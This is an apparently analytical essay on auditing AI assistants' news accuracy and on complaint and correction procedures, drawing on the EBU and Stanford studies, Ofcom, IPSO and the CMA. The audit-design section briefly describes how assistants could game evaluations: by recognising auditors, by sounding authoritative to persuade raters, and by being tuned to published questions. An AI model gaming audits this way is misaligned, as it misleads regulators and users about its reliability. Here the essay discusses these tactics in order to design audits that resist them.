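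The study has several weaknesses as evidence for regulation. The journalists who rated the answers worked for organisations that compete with assistants for audiences, and the report proposes that regulators consider giving public broadcasters' content more prominence in assistants. Hiding the assistants' names stopped the journalists from favouring one company over another, but they still knew that a machine had written everything they were rating. Each broadcaster's project team then checked the significant issues its journalists reported. That check would remove false alarms more readily than find errors the journalists had missed, so some of the bias may favour the assistants.

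Each prompt also began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would add and which may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The broadcasters lifted their blocks on AI companies for the test, so assistants had access to material they may not normally get.

Nobody rated human journalism in the same way. The report concedes that all news organisations occasionally make errors of this type. The assistants' 20% rate of significant inaccuracies would look terrible if the same journalists had found such inaccuracies in 2% of ordinary web articles, but much less unusual if they had found them in 12%.

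The study covered only news. Which?, the British consumer group, asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights in September 2025, and one of its experts complained of "far too many inaccuracies". This suggests that the problem extends beyond news, but 40 questions are too few to show how far.

The figures were also soon out of date. During the test, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT by the time the EBU published the results.

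### What a sample can show

Auditors can work out beforehand how many answers they need. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $d$ at 95% confidence, the number is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

To estimate a rate near 20% with a margin of 3 percentage points, auditors need $3.84 \times 0.16 / 0.0009$, or about 683 answers. If they repeated the audit many times, about 95% of their estimates would be within 3 points of the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

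The EBU study had between 675 and 681 answers from each assistant, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The best assistant had accuracy problems in 18% of its answers and the worst in 22%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Gemini had sourcing problems more often than the other assistants, and that difference is too large to be easily explained by chance.

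Those margins are too generous, though, because the formula assumes that every answer is a separate draw, and the 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions. Some questions were much harder than others. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, against 48% on whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different 30 questions could have produced a noticeably different total. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size,

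$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ measures how alike the answers to one question are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Here $m$ is about 90. If $\rho$ is only 0.05, the 2,709 answers are worth about 500 independent ones, and the margin on the 45% grows from just under 2 points to more than 4. The headline survives that, but small differences between assistants don't.

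Measuring very low error rates requires much larger samples. If an auditor checks $n$ answers and finds no errors, the true rate is probably below $3/n$, because at that rate a sample with no errors would occur only about 5% of the time. A perfect score on 3,000 answers shows only that the error rate is probably below 0.1%. An assistant that gives ten million answers a day could still make almost 10,000 errors daily.

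### The audits of 2026

The most detailed test of newer models comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a 2026 Stanford paper by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues. They tested six models, all with web search, on 14 consecutive days in February. Each day their software collected stories from six BBC regional services, and Gemini 3 Flash turned them into 150 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. The models gave 12,600 answers.

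On four of the days, the researchers also changed one fact in each question from the US and Canada service, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. They tested four of the models on these false-premise questions.

| Model | Right on ordinary questions | Right when the question contained a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% |
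| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested |

The scores on ordinary questions overstate the models' accuracy. Each question had five options, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time, but with search switched off, models still scored 51% to 61% on events that took place after their training ended. They evidently inferred a good deal from the options. When the researchers repeated one day's test in April without options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average and by 11 to 13 for the best systems, which would leave those systems in the low to mid 80s.

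Most of the mistakes came from searching. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, sorts the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39%, the model found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it relied on a related article that gave different facts. These problems affected Hindi most because the models tended to fall back on English sources such as Wikipedia. In Hindi, 79% of answers were right, compared with 89% to 91% in the other regions.

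One of the Hindi errors also shows a problem with the marking. The BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A model found an industry website that put the share at 10% to 12%, answered 10%, and was marked wrong. It relied on the wrong article, but its answer may still have been correct. Li and colleagues objected to this practice of treating agreement with a reference answer as truth. If a regulator fined a company over such an answer, the fine should be overturned on appeal.

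Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a 2026 test that produced a quite different ranking. Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges and calibrates them against human experts, found at least one verifiable factual error in about 30% of answers. ChatGPT did best, with errors in about 9% of answers, followed by Gemini at 25%, Claude at 41% and Grok at 43%. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the test used more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained an error. Newspapers also reported that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Like the EBU's 45%, that figure combines different faults.

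So Grok came second of six at Stanford and last of four at Forum AI, while OpenAI's models went the other way. Different versions and questions may explain part of this. Length probably matters too, because Forum AI counted answers with at least one error of any size. If an answer makes $k$ separate claims and each has a chance $c$ of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one error is

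$$1-(1-c)^k$$

If 1% of an assistant's claims are wrong, an answer with 10 claims contains at least one error about 10% of the time, and an answer with 40 claims about 33% of the time. An assistant could therefore lower its error rate per answer by writing less, without becoming more reliable. An audit should report errors per claim as well as per answer.

Assistants did better against deliberate propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions that NPR staff and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The EBU left Google's AI Overviews out of its study because they often didn't appear for current news, so its figures may exclude one of the weaker products.

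The NPR result is encouraging after NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which found that ten leading tools repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The rate rose as the tools stopped declining to answer. But NPR asked about different stories, and NewsGuard's regular audits are small. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in May, including ChatGPT-5.2, on only ten false claims.

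The only close comparison of error rates over time is within the BBC's own data. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers from December 2024 and in 37% of 237 answers from spring 2025. This 14-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 8 points. Inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of 7 points. The second round also had fewer questions on fast-moving stories, which are the hardest for assistants.

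There is no directly comparable figure for the period since then. The EBU was still citing its 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television. The Stanford scores make it likely that assistants have improved on clear questions about well-reported events, and Suzgun and colleagues say the best earlier systems scored only 70% to 80% on comparable tests. The results on false premises and Forum AI's results on longer answers are too poor to call the problem solved. Companies have since replaced most of these models.

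### Errors that audits miss

An audit of a few thousand answers would almost never find an error like the one in Munich. Suppose an assistant gives 10 million answers a day, and one in 100,000 makes a serious false accusation against somebody. The assistant would make 100 such accusations a day, but a random sample of 3,000 answers would have only about a 3% chance of including at least one. An auditor would need to check about 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one.

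A false accusation that is rare across all answers may be frequent for the person accused. In the Munich case, Google's overviews repeated similar accusations for weeks. An assistant can be right about nearly everybody and wrong about one plumber every time a customer looks her up. An average over all answers weights each question by how often people ask it, so errors about the plumber barely change the result. The Open Data Institute (ODI) found the same kind of pattern when it tested models on questions about British public services. The results were very uneven, with a long tail of bad answers that an average would hide.

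Raters would also have trouble recognising such an error. Anyone can check who the pope is, but if an answer claims that a local builder went to prison in 2014, a rater may find nothing online that confirms or contradicts it and let it pass.

Auditors can find more false accusations by sampling more heavily from the questions likely to produce them. If one question in a thousand pairs a private person's name with a word like "fraud" or "arrested", and 1% of the answers to those questions contain a false accusation, the overall rate is the same one in 100,000, but a sample of 3,000 drawn only from those questions would turn up about 30 cases. This would show whether an assistant has a serious problem with false accusations. It would still miss most of the people falsely accused, so they need a way to complain.

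### Designing an audit

A regulator could avoid many of the faults in these studies with a fairly simple procedure.

1. Draw questions at random from what people really ask.
2. Put each prompt to the assistant several times, on different days.
3. Test the product the public uses, and record its version and settings.
4. Hide from the raters who or what wrote each answer.
5. Have two people rate the same answers, and publish how often they agree.
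6. Keep some of the questions secret.

At every step of the measurement, a company could cheat and an honest auditor could make a mistake. The EBU's search queries and Stanford's machine-written questions may not resemble what people type into an assistant. Real questions are stored on the provider's servers, so the provider could withhold awkward ones. It might also remove personal names to protect privacy, which would exclude the questions where a wrong answer can hurt an individual. The regulator should draw the sample itself, under confidentiality rules. To check that nothing is missing, its staff can ask a few hundred questions from ordinary accounts and then look for those questions in the provider's answer records.

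Repeating prompts shows whether an assistant answers consistently. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. It found many reliable answers, but also outdated figures and rules for one part of the UK that chatbots presented as applying everywhere. A single day's test could have missed some of these errors. However, a provider that notices a question repeated every day can store a good answer to it, so auditors should vary the wording and the time. They also shouldn't count 70 answers to the same question as answers to 70 different questions.

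Companies most often dispute which version an auditor tested. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported misinformation from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, which it had tested through an API, the connection developers use. Google and OpenAI objected that consumers don't get their answers that way. The objection is reasonable, because the consumer app may add its own instructions and search tools. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional thinking, notes that researchers "almost never" test the chat interfaces people use. Subscription level, location and language can also change an answer, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*.

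A provider that can recognise an auditor can send the auditor's questions to a better model than ordinary users get. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. Auditors should therefore use ordinary accounts and check the answers they get against the answer records for similar questions from real users. If the provider changes the model during the audit, the auditor should report the results from before and after the change separately, because they describe different products.

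Blind rating works only if raters can't tell where each answer came from. Assistants' answers often have recognisable layout and phrasing, so all the answers should be in the same plain format. Ideally, the test would also include answers to the same questions written by journalists with a search engine and a time limit, which would supply the human comparison the EBU study lacked. The raters should come from neither broadcasters nor AI companies. Even then, a provider could train its model to sound careful and authoritative, which may persuade a hurried rater without making the answers more accurate, so raters need enough time to check facts.

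Agreement between raters can look better than it is. Suppose two raters each mark 20% of answers as inaccurate and agree on 84% of them. If they had marked at random, they would still have agreed on 68%, since both would pass most answers. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, takes this into account:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, so $\kappa$ is $0.16/0.32$, or 0.5. The raters' agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect, so a regulator shouldn't base a large fine on their marks. A shared list of error types with examples, such as the one in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), should help raters agree more often. But training them until they always agree may teach them all to make the same mistake.

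AI judges are much cheaper than human ones and allow far bigger samples. But when errors are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can outnumber the real errors, a problem Ofcom's pilot will also face. AI judges may also miss the same kinds of errors that the models they mark make. Suzgun and colleagues warn that Gemini 3 Flash might have had a slight advantage because it wrote their questions, and that readers shouldn't make much of its lead of less than a point over Grok 4. People should re-mark a random sample of what an AI judge has marked.

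Secrecy is the hardest to keep up. Full Fact published its questions and model answers, which lets anyone check its marking but also lets companies fix those 22 answers and nothing else. Withholding the questions only partly prevents this, because the provider sees each one as soon as the auditor asks it. An auditor should therefore stop treating a question as secret after one round, publish it with the results and write new ones, which is fairly easy when the subject is news. It can keep asking some of the published questions as a check. If an assistant gets 95% of those right but only 80% of equally hard new ones, its provider has probably prepared it for the published questions.

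## Receiving and deciding complaints

If an assistant falsely says that a builder has been in prison, the builder needs somewhere to complain, because an audit will probably miss the error. Ofcom and IPSO both take complaints from the public for free and follow broadly similar steps, many of which would also work for assistants.

### Who may complain, and to whom first

Anyone can complain to Ofcom about the accuracy of a news programme, even if it didn't mention them. Ofcom's *Procedures for handling complaints, investigations and sanctions on TV, radio and video-on-demand* lists a separate route for fairness and privacy complaints, which only the person affected or someone acting for them can use.

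IPSO's *Regulations* (2024) allow complaints from people directly affected by an alleged breach and, in significant cases, from groups representing them. A third party can complain only to correct a significant inaccuracy. When one does, IPSO must consider the position of the person most closely involved, who may not want the story in the news again.

Accepting complaints from third parties matters even more for assistants than for newspapers, because a user who gets a false answer about a stranger may be the only person who has read it. Other errors, such as a wrong polling date, have no identifiable victim. Providers should therefore accept complaints from anyone, but they should contact the person named in an answer before publishing anything about the case.

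ITV's viewers can complain directly to Ofcom. A separate document, Ofcom's *Procedures for investigating breaches of content standards on BBC broadcasting services* (2017), covers complaints about the BBC. Viewers normally have to complain to the BBC and receive its final response before going to Ofcom. If the BBC's initial replies don't satisfy them, they can ask its Executive Complaints Unit, which is separate from the programme-makers, for a ruling.

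IPSO accepts complaints directly, then usually forwards them to the publisher and gives the two sides up to 28 days to settle. An editor can offer remedies that IPSO can't order, such as an apology or a follow-up story.

The provider of an assistant should also get the first chance to correct an error, because it has the evidence and can often change an answer the same day. But some people will give up before they reach anyone independent, which is the main risk of the BBC's system. IPSO's fixed 28-day period is better because a publisher can't prolong it by failing to reply, but it would still be too long for a wrong polling date. IPSO can step in earlier if it considers this essential. A rule for assistants could set a deadline of two working days for errors about voting, medicines or alleged crimes, and 14 days for everything else.

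### Time limits and first assessment

Ofcom generally wants complaints about broadcast content within 20 working days. IPSO allows four months from publication, or up to 12 months if the article is still online and IPSO can still investigate fairly.

An assistant may repeat the same falsehood to someone else later. The time limit for complaints should therefore run from the day the complainant learned of the answer, and each new answer containing the error should restart it. But the provider can't properly investigate an old answer after deleting the evidence.

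IPSO's staff first check whether a complaint is within IPSO's remit and shows a possible breach. According to IPSO's *Our complaints process*, people who hear nothing within 21 days can assume that IPSO has closed the case, but those complaining about coverage of themselves always get a reply. InPublishing, a trade magazine, reports that IPSO sought more discretion over hopeless complaints after a review of the work involved in writing individual rejection letters. Ofcom once proposed to stop telling complainants the outcome under its general procedures for broadcasters, but Wiggin reports that it dropped the idea. An AI company should reply to every complainant, because it can write letters at almost no cost.

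IPSO asks complainants for a copy of the article and an explanation of how it breaks the code. A "report an error" button under each AI answer could attach a copy of the answer automatically, so the user would only have to mark the false statement and say what was wrong with it. The provider shouldn't demand proof at this stage. A builder can't easily prove that he has never been to prison, so if an answer makes a damaging claim about a named person, the provider should have to show what supports it.

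### Recordings and answer records

Television companies licensed by Ofcom must keep recordings of their programmes for 60 days, and radio stations for 42. Both must hand over recordings if Ofcom asks. Failing to do so is itself a breach of the licence, so a broadcaster can't escape an investigation by losing the recording.

The answer record would do the same job for assistants. It should cover the earlier conversation and the provider's hidden instructions as well as the disputed answer, since either could explain the error. Providers should keep it for at least four months, to match IPSO's time limit. If an assistant gave 100 million answers a day and each record took up 50 kilobytes, mostly text from web pages, four months of records would fill about 600 terabytes. Storing them would cost very roughly £10,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices.

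Privacy is a much bigger obstacle than cost. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. In 2025, a US judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds, and the obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. A permanent rule would need strict limits on access:

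- Users can see their own records.
- The provider's complaints staff can open a record only when a complaint concerns it.
- The regulator can see the records relevant to a case, without the user's account details.
- A complainant who isn't the user can see the disputed statement and its sources, but not the conversation.

If a user deletes a conversation, the provider could erase the prompt and account details but keep the answer and its sources until the four months are up. This compromise is imperfect because an answer that begins "Your rash is probably" reveals much about the question.

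Without a record, the complainant has to rely on a screenshot. Anyone can fake one in about a minute by editing the text in a web browser, and even a genuine screenshot may leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for fiction. An investigator who enters the same prompt may not get the same error, because of random sampling, new search results or a new model, so failing to reproduce it doesn't show that the complainant lied. If a provider can't produce a record that it had a duty to keep, the regulator should accept a plausible screenshot as evidence of what the user saw.

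Running a prompt repeatedly can partly replace a recording. If an error appears in 5% of an assistant's answers to a prompt, 20 independent runs have a 64% chance of producing it at least once, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. Investigators can also give the model the documents stored in the answer record, which helps show whether the search or the model caused the error.

A regulator needs the record to see what one user received and repeated runs to see how often the error happens now. If the provider has already replaced the model, new runs will test only its successor, so providers should keep old versions available to the regulator for the same four months.

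### Decision and review

If the two sides can't settle, an IPSO complaints officer questions them while trying to mediate, normally giving each seven days to answer. The Complaints Committee then decides the complaint. Its 12 members are a chair, six independent people and five with experience of the industry, and none can be a serving editor of a publication that IPSO could regulate. The committee can use only evidence that both sides have seen. If it finds a breach, it can order a correction or the publication of its ruling. At Ofcom, staff send the broadcaster a provisional finding, consider its comments and publish a decision, usually aiming to finish within 50 working days.

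IPSO's *Complaints FAQs* put the time for a case that goes to the committee at three to six months. A provider might replace its model twice in that time. Most cases about assistants ought to be quicker, because they involve a single disputed statement and no reporter or confidential source to interview. A provisional finding is still useful, since the provider may know of a fault that would change the finding, but five working days for comments should be enough.

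IPSO's rule on shared evidence is harder to adapt. If an assistant falsely accuses a builder when a customer asks about him, the builder shouldn't see the customer's private conversation, but he can't respond properly to evidence he knows nothing about. The regulator could give him a summary that leaves out anything that identifies the customer. If the wording of the prompt is crucial and would reveal who wrote it, the regulator should try to decide the case using repeated runs of the assistant instead.

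Either side can ask for a review of an IPSO decision within 14 days, but only on the ground that the process was substantially flawed. An independent reviewer can then make the committee reconsider. Broadcasters can challenge Ofcom's decisions in court, as GB News did. A regulator for assistants should also reopen a case when someone produces new evidence about the facts, because it will rule on thousands of small factual points and will sometimes get one wrong, as the Stanford test may have done with India's share of merchant sailors.

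### People who never see the answer

All these procedures start with someone noticing an error. The people most harmed by an assistant's error often can't notice it, because the assistant makes the false statement to a stranger. The Munich publishers, by contrast, found the accusations against them by searching for their own shop.

IPSO's committee cannot make inquiries about accuracy without a complaint, though it can under other parts of the Editors' Code. Ofcom can start an investigation on its own initiative, and a regulator for assistants needs the same power. Whenever the regulator confirms a serious false claim, it also needs the provider to search its answer records and report how many people received the claim.

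People could also ask a provider to test what its assistant says about them. The provider's software would ask the assistant a standard set of questions about the person, 60 times each, and send the person any damaging claims it made. A determined stranger could find out almost all of this by asking the same questions. The provider should not search real conversations for the person's name and show them the results, because that would reveal that somebody had been asking about them.

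Individuals in the UK can already complain under data protection law. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to help people make data protection complaints, acknowledge them within 30 days and report the outcome, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *New UK Data Protection Complaints Procedure*. The builder could probably use this procedure, since a false report of a prison sentence is inaccurate personal data. Thirty days is a long time to wait for an acknowledgement, although the law firm Michelmores, in *Are you ready for the new requirement for a data protection complaints*, recommends sorting complaints within one working day and escalating the urgent ones. Neither a company nor a voter given the wrong polling date can use this procedure.

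### What the CMA required of Google

In 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered in detail a complaints process for AI answers and rejected it. The CMA can set rules of conduct for companies that it designates as having "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in a digital market. It designated Google for general search in October 2025, consulted on rules about publishers' content in January 2026, and imposed them on 3 June.

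Most attention went to publishers' new right to keep their content out of Google's AI features without disappearing from ordinary search results. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to explain how it uses publishers' content, give them figures on how users engage with it, and attribute it properly. Most of the requirement was due to take effect in early December, six months after the decision.

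The attribution rule is the part closest to an accuracy duty. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the full decision, requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately, and to give users a clear way to reach it. Google may consider user experience, design and the diversity of sources. Many publishers wanted a stronger rule, such as a minimum standard or a duty to make attribution "prominent", but the CMA didn't want to prescribe a design.

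This is a conduct duty, so a wrong attribution doesn't necessarily break it. It covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature, but not the separate Gemini assistant, where the CMA expects competition to encourage good attribution. OpenAI and other companies without strategic market status have no such duty.

The CMA originally wanted more information about errors. Its January proposal would have required Google to publish the steps it takes to ensure and measure the factuality of its AI answers, and the accompanying notes referred to factuality metrics. Google objected that this would reveal commercial secrets and that publishers couldn't do anything useful with the information.

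In June, the CMA removed the metrics from the notes. It accepted that AI answers can't always be accurate, and that publishing figures for Google alone could put it at a disadvantage, since nobody could compare them with rivals' figures. The CMA also had no evidence that Google was less factual than similar services. Google still has to explain how it ensures and measures factuality, but it doesn't have to publish the results.

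### The complaints process the CMA refused

Publishers told the CMA that they had no good way to deal with AI answers that misreported their work. The CMA's January consultation paper, *Publisher conduct requirement*, quotes Iconic Media, a local news publisher. Iconic wanted quick ways to report misleading uses of its content and get them corrected, and said it couldn't possibly check Google's answers by hand at scale.

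Google pointed to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its AI answers. Anyone who presses thumbs down can choose "Not factually correct" as the reason. Google receives hundreds of thousands of these responses a day worldwide and considers them in aggregate. It argued that this suits a system that generates text from probabilities, because no simple tweak will fix one wrong answer. It said a large amount of feedback can, however, reveal a systematic fault.

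In January, the CMA saw some value in the buttons but recognised that publishers get no reply and can't see the data Google collects. It still thought a full complaints process would be more burdensome than necessary, because Google would have to read and prioritise complaints from what could be a significant fraction of the billions of websites in its index, and the AI answers were hard to reproduce. The CMA preferred to let publishers withdraw individual pages from AI answers.

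The publishers were not persuaded. Guardian Media Group said in its *GMG response* that the buttons were publishers' only recourse at present. It thought the CMA's word "limitations" played down the damage that false news does to public safety and brands, and it asked for a way to complain in real time. Impress' *Response to the Competition and Market Authority’s (CMA) Consultation*, a joint submission with four publishers' organisations, added that users would lose out too, because they would get either an inaccurate answer or one without the withdrawn source.

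The CMA confirmed its refusal in June. Its final requirement also leaves out a simpler idea from January, which was to let publishers give "Not factually correct" as the reason for withdrawing a page. Publishers' trade bodies still welcomed the package as a whole, according to Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*.

The CMA was right that thumbs-down data can help Google find common faults. But in its main argument against a complaints process, the CMA confused the number of website owners who could complain with the number who would. Most will never notice an error about their sites, and many who do won't complain to Google. The CMA gave no estimate of how many complaints to expect.

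Answers are hard to replicate, which is a good reason to require records of them but doesn't justify refusing complaints, since Google can keep a copy of what it showed users, as broadcasters do.

Withdrawing a page is also a poor substitute for correcting an answer. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a council will close two libraries, but an AI Overview gives the number as ten. To try to stop the error, the newspaper would have to remove its accurate article, and the overview might then rely on a worse source or still give the number as ten. Google told the CMA that withdrawing pages might not cure systematic errors, because its answers vary. Page-level withdrawal won't be compulsory until March 2027. In the Munich case, it would have achieved nothing, because none of the linked pages contained the central accusation.

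Two weeks after refusing this complaints process, the CMA required Google to let publishers raise concerns about search rankings. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, had asked for the ranking process to include deadlines, reasoned decisions and wider access to an independent appeal. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) limits these complaints to actions Google takes by hand and material changes that may harm UK markets, so it should produce far fewer complaints than AI answers would. But the CMA clearly didn't think the size of Google's index ruled out every kind of complaint. It could have limited complaints about AI answers in a similar way, for example to significant errors a publisher had documented.

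The reasoning on metrics is partly circular. The CMA had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than its rivals, but nobody can make that comparison well unless the companies publish comparable figures. NPR found that AI search summaries handled propaganda worse than chatbots did, which suggests the comparison would be worth making. The point about competitive disadvantage is stronger, but it would not apply under a law that required the same figures from every large provider.

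The CMA was using competition powers to improve publishers' choices, and it has to keep its requirements proportionate to that aim. It was not trying to protect a voter or a falsely accused builder, who have no web page to withdraw. Its decision is therefore weak evidence that a complaints process would be too onerous under an accuracy law. Its monitoring will not settle the matter either. The CMA dropped a planned independent audit at the outset in favour of reports from Google, and it may judge attribution partly by how many links appear in AI answers, which does not measure whether the answers match the linked pages.

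### How many complaints to expect

A rough calculation gives a better idea of the burden. Every input here is invented. If an assistant gives $A$ factual answers a day, a share $w$ of them are significantly wrong and a share $c$ of the wrong ones lead to a complaint, the number of complaints a year is

$$N = 365 \times A \times w \times c$$

If AI assistants give 100 million answers a day, 1% of them are wrong, and one in every 10,000 wrong answers leads to a complaint, there will be 100 complaints a day, or 36,500 a year. Ofcom receives more than that about broadcasting each year.

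The complaint rate is the least certain input. A convenient complaint button might raise it to one in 1,000, or 365,000 complaints a year. People also complain about correct answers. If one in a million of those drew a complaint, that would add about 36,000 a year, nearly doubling the original total.

The provider would do most of this work, since it handles complaints first. Suppose staff need ten minutes to sort each complaint and five hours to investigate it, and each employee works 1,500 hours a year. Sorting and investigating all 36,500 complaints would take 126 people. At £60,000 each, they would cost about £7.6 million a year, which would not ruin a company answering 100 million questions a day. Investigating every complaint separately would still be wasteful, because many would concern the same errors.

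When many people complain to IPSO about the same point of fact, it picks one "lead" complaint or combines them all into a "summary" complaint, and tells everyone the result. To see how much work this would save, suppose that 5% of complaints concern false statements about named people, 60% concern errors reported by several people, with an average of 20 complaints per error, and the remaining 35% concern errors reported only once.

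| Rule | Investigations | Complaints that get a decision | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every complaint | 36,500 | 36,500 | 126 |
| Investigate only complaints about named people | 1,825 | 1,825 | 10 |
| Investigate those, and each repeated error once | 2,920 | 23,725 | 14 |

Grouping repeated errors is clearly worthwhile, because it lets four more people settle almost 22,000 more complaints. If the same 14 people instead investigated complaints in the order they arrived, they would complete about 4,000 a year, and most of the people falsely accused would wait behind complaints about minor errors, such as wrong museum opening hours.

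Staff should sort complaints first by how much harm the error could do, and then by whether it concerns a named person. Named people deserve priority at the second step because they can suffer serious harm from errors that audits miss. Sorting by harm first puts an error about a medicine dose ahead of almost everything else, even though it concerns no named person. It also lets staff delay a complaint about a minister whose job title is slightly out of date, since the error is minor and the minister has a press office.

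A provider should not assume that an error is rare because only one person has reported it. If users complain about one in 10,000 wrong answers, a single complaint could easily mean that thousands of people have received the same false answer. Before setting such a complaint aside, the provider's software should run the prompt 20 times and search the answer records for the same claim. Running these prompts for every complaint would take 730,000 runs a year, less than 1% of the answers the assistant gives in a day. The provider should then rank errors by how many people received them, because ranking by the number of complaints would let an organised campaign push its complaints ahead of more widespread errors.

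The other 12,775 complaints would go to the auditors, who should use them to decide where to look. If 40 people report different mistakes about bus times in Wales, perhaps none of the mistakes justifies an investigation on its own, but the next audit should include several hundred questions about Welsh buses. The provider should tell the 40 people what it has done with their complaints and correct any mistake it can confirm in a few minutes. The auditors shouldn't use the complaints to estimate the error rate, because people who complain are not a random sample of users.

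Some complainants will reject the provider's decision. If they did so in one in ten of the 2,920 investigations, the regulator would receive 292 cases a year about this assistant. Six people could handle them even if each case took 30 hours.

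## Correcting errors and reaching the people who saw them

A newspaper correction fixes the error and also tells the readers who were misled. An AI assistant's provider can fix future answers without telling anyone who received the wrong one, as Google did with the overview in the Munich case. British media rules don't let broadcasters or newspapers simply change what they put out next.

### Rule 5.2

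Rule 5.2 of the Broadcasting Code requires broadcasters to acknowledge significant mistakes in news and correct them on air quickly, normally at a suitable point in the schedule. Ofcom explains Rule 5.1 at length in its guidance, but under Rule 5.2 it only lists four past decisions, so readers have to work out what "quickly" means from the cases.

Channel 4 News broke the accuracy rule but not the correction rule. On 22 March 2017, hours after an attacker murdered five people at Westminster, the programme relied on one source to name him as Abu Izzadeen. Izzadeen was in prison, and his brother contacted the newsroom during the broadcast to say so. At 7.35pm, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *Reporting terrorist attacks* (2017), the programme began to back away from the claim, and it corrected the story and apologised the next evening. Channel 4 also dropped the report from the repeat on its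 +1 channel. This kept the error from being broadcast again, while the on-air statements informed people who had already heard it.

Wilkins (2017) reports in *Channel 4 News breached Ofcom's Code* that Ofcom thought this was fast enough for Rule 5.2. Ofcom still found a breach of Rule 5.1, because the error was "of such magnitude and given such prominence" that the later steps did not fully make up for it. Interviewers had spent much of the programme asking guests about a man who had nothing to do with the attack. Ofcom ordered Channel 4 to read out a summary of its findings.

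Channel 5 broke both rules over a mistake on 6 September 2018, when a newsreader said that two Russian suspects had "killed" the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter, who had both survived. The script, which she had rehearsed, said "poisoned". Nobody at the channel noticed and no viewer complained to it. Ofcom (2018) raised the mistake on 13 September, and Channel 5 corrected it and apologised after the 9pm bulletin that day, in the same slot as the original. Ofcom accepted that the channel had acted properly once it knew, but a week was too long to leave the mistake uncorrected.

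Ofcom measures the time taken to correct an error from the broadcast, not the complaint, which in effect obliges broadcasters to look for their own mistakes. A channel can review a short bulletin, but an AI provider can't reread ten million answers a day. Yet if the time ran only from a complaint, the provider would have a reason not to look for errors. A fairer rule would start counting when the provider learned of the error or when reasonable checks would have revealed it. For example, a provider ought to know about an error if 30 users have pressed "Not factually correct" under answers about the same polling date.

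After the BBC made a mistake about Alex Salmond, the reporter posted a clarification on Twitter, the BBC put a correction on its website, and that night's News at Ten described Salmond's position accurately. The Independent reports that Ofcom still objected because the BBC had not acknowledged or corrected the mistake on air. Getting the story right later doesn't help viewers who don't know the earlier version was wrong. Similarly, an assistant that tells someone the wrong date hasn't corrected the mistake if it later gives the right date without mentioning the error.

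### Due prominence

The Editors' Code requires publishers to correct a significant inaccuracy "promptly and with due prominence" and to apologise where appropriate. As with the broadcasting rules, a publisher can fail to take enough care over accuracy and still meet its duty to correct the error. Express.co.uk reported that a teenager missing in Morocco had just posted a photograph of himself in Marrakech, but the picture came from an earlier bank holiday in Bristol. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026) records that IPSO found the site careless for not checking the date, but accepted its prompt correction and apology. In the Dyson case, Mail Online took enough care but failed in its duty to correct.

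Under IPSO's *Due prominence in printed media* (2022), a correction needs due prominence, which is not necessarily equal to that of the error. The factors include how serious the breach was, where it appeared, its consequences and what the publisher has already done about it. A correction usually belongs on the same page as the error or further forward, unless the paper has an established corrections column. The Press and Journal offered to correct a page-three story on page five or six, where its corrections tended to appear, but IPSO said a slot that moved around was not an established column. When Metro's front page wrongly reported a rise in deaths from illness at home during the pandemic, IPSO let the paper publish the ruling on page two but required a reference to it on the front page. Impress's *Standards Code* is stricter and says that due prominence "should normally be equal prominence".

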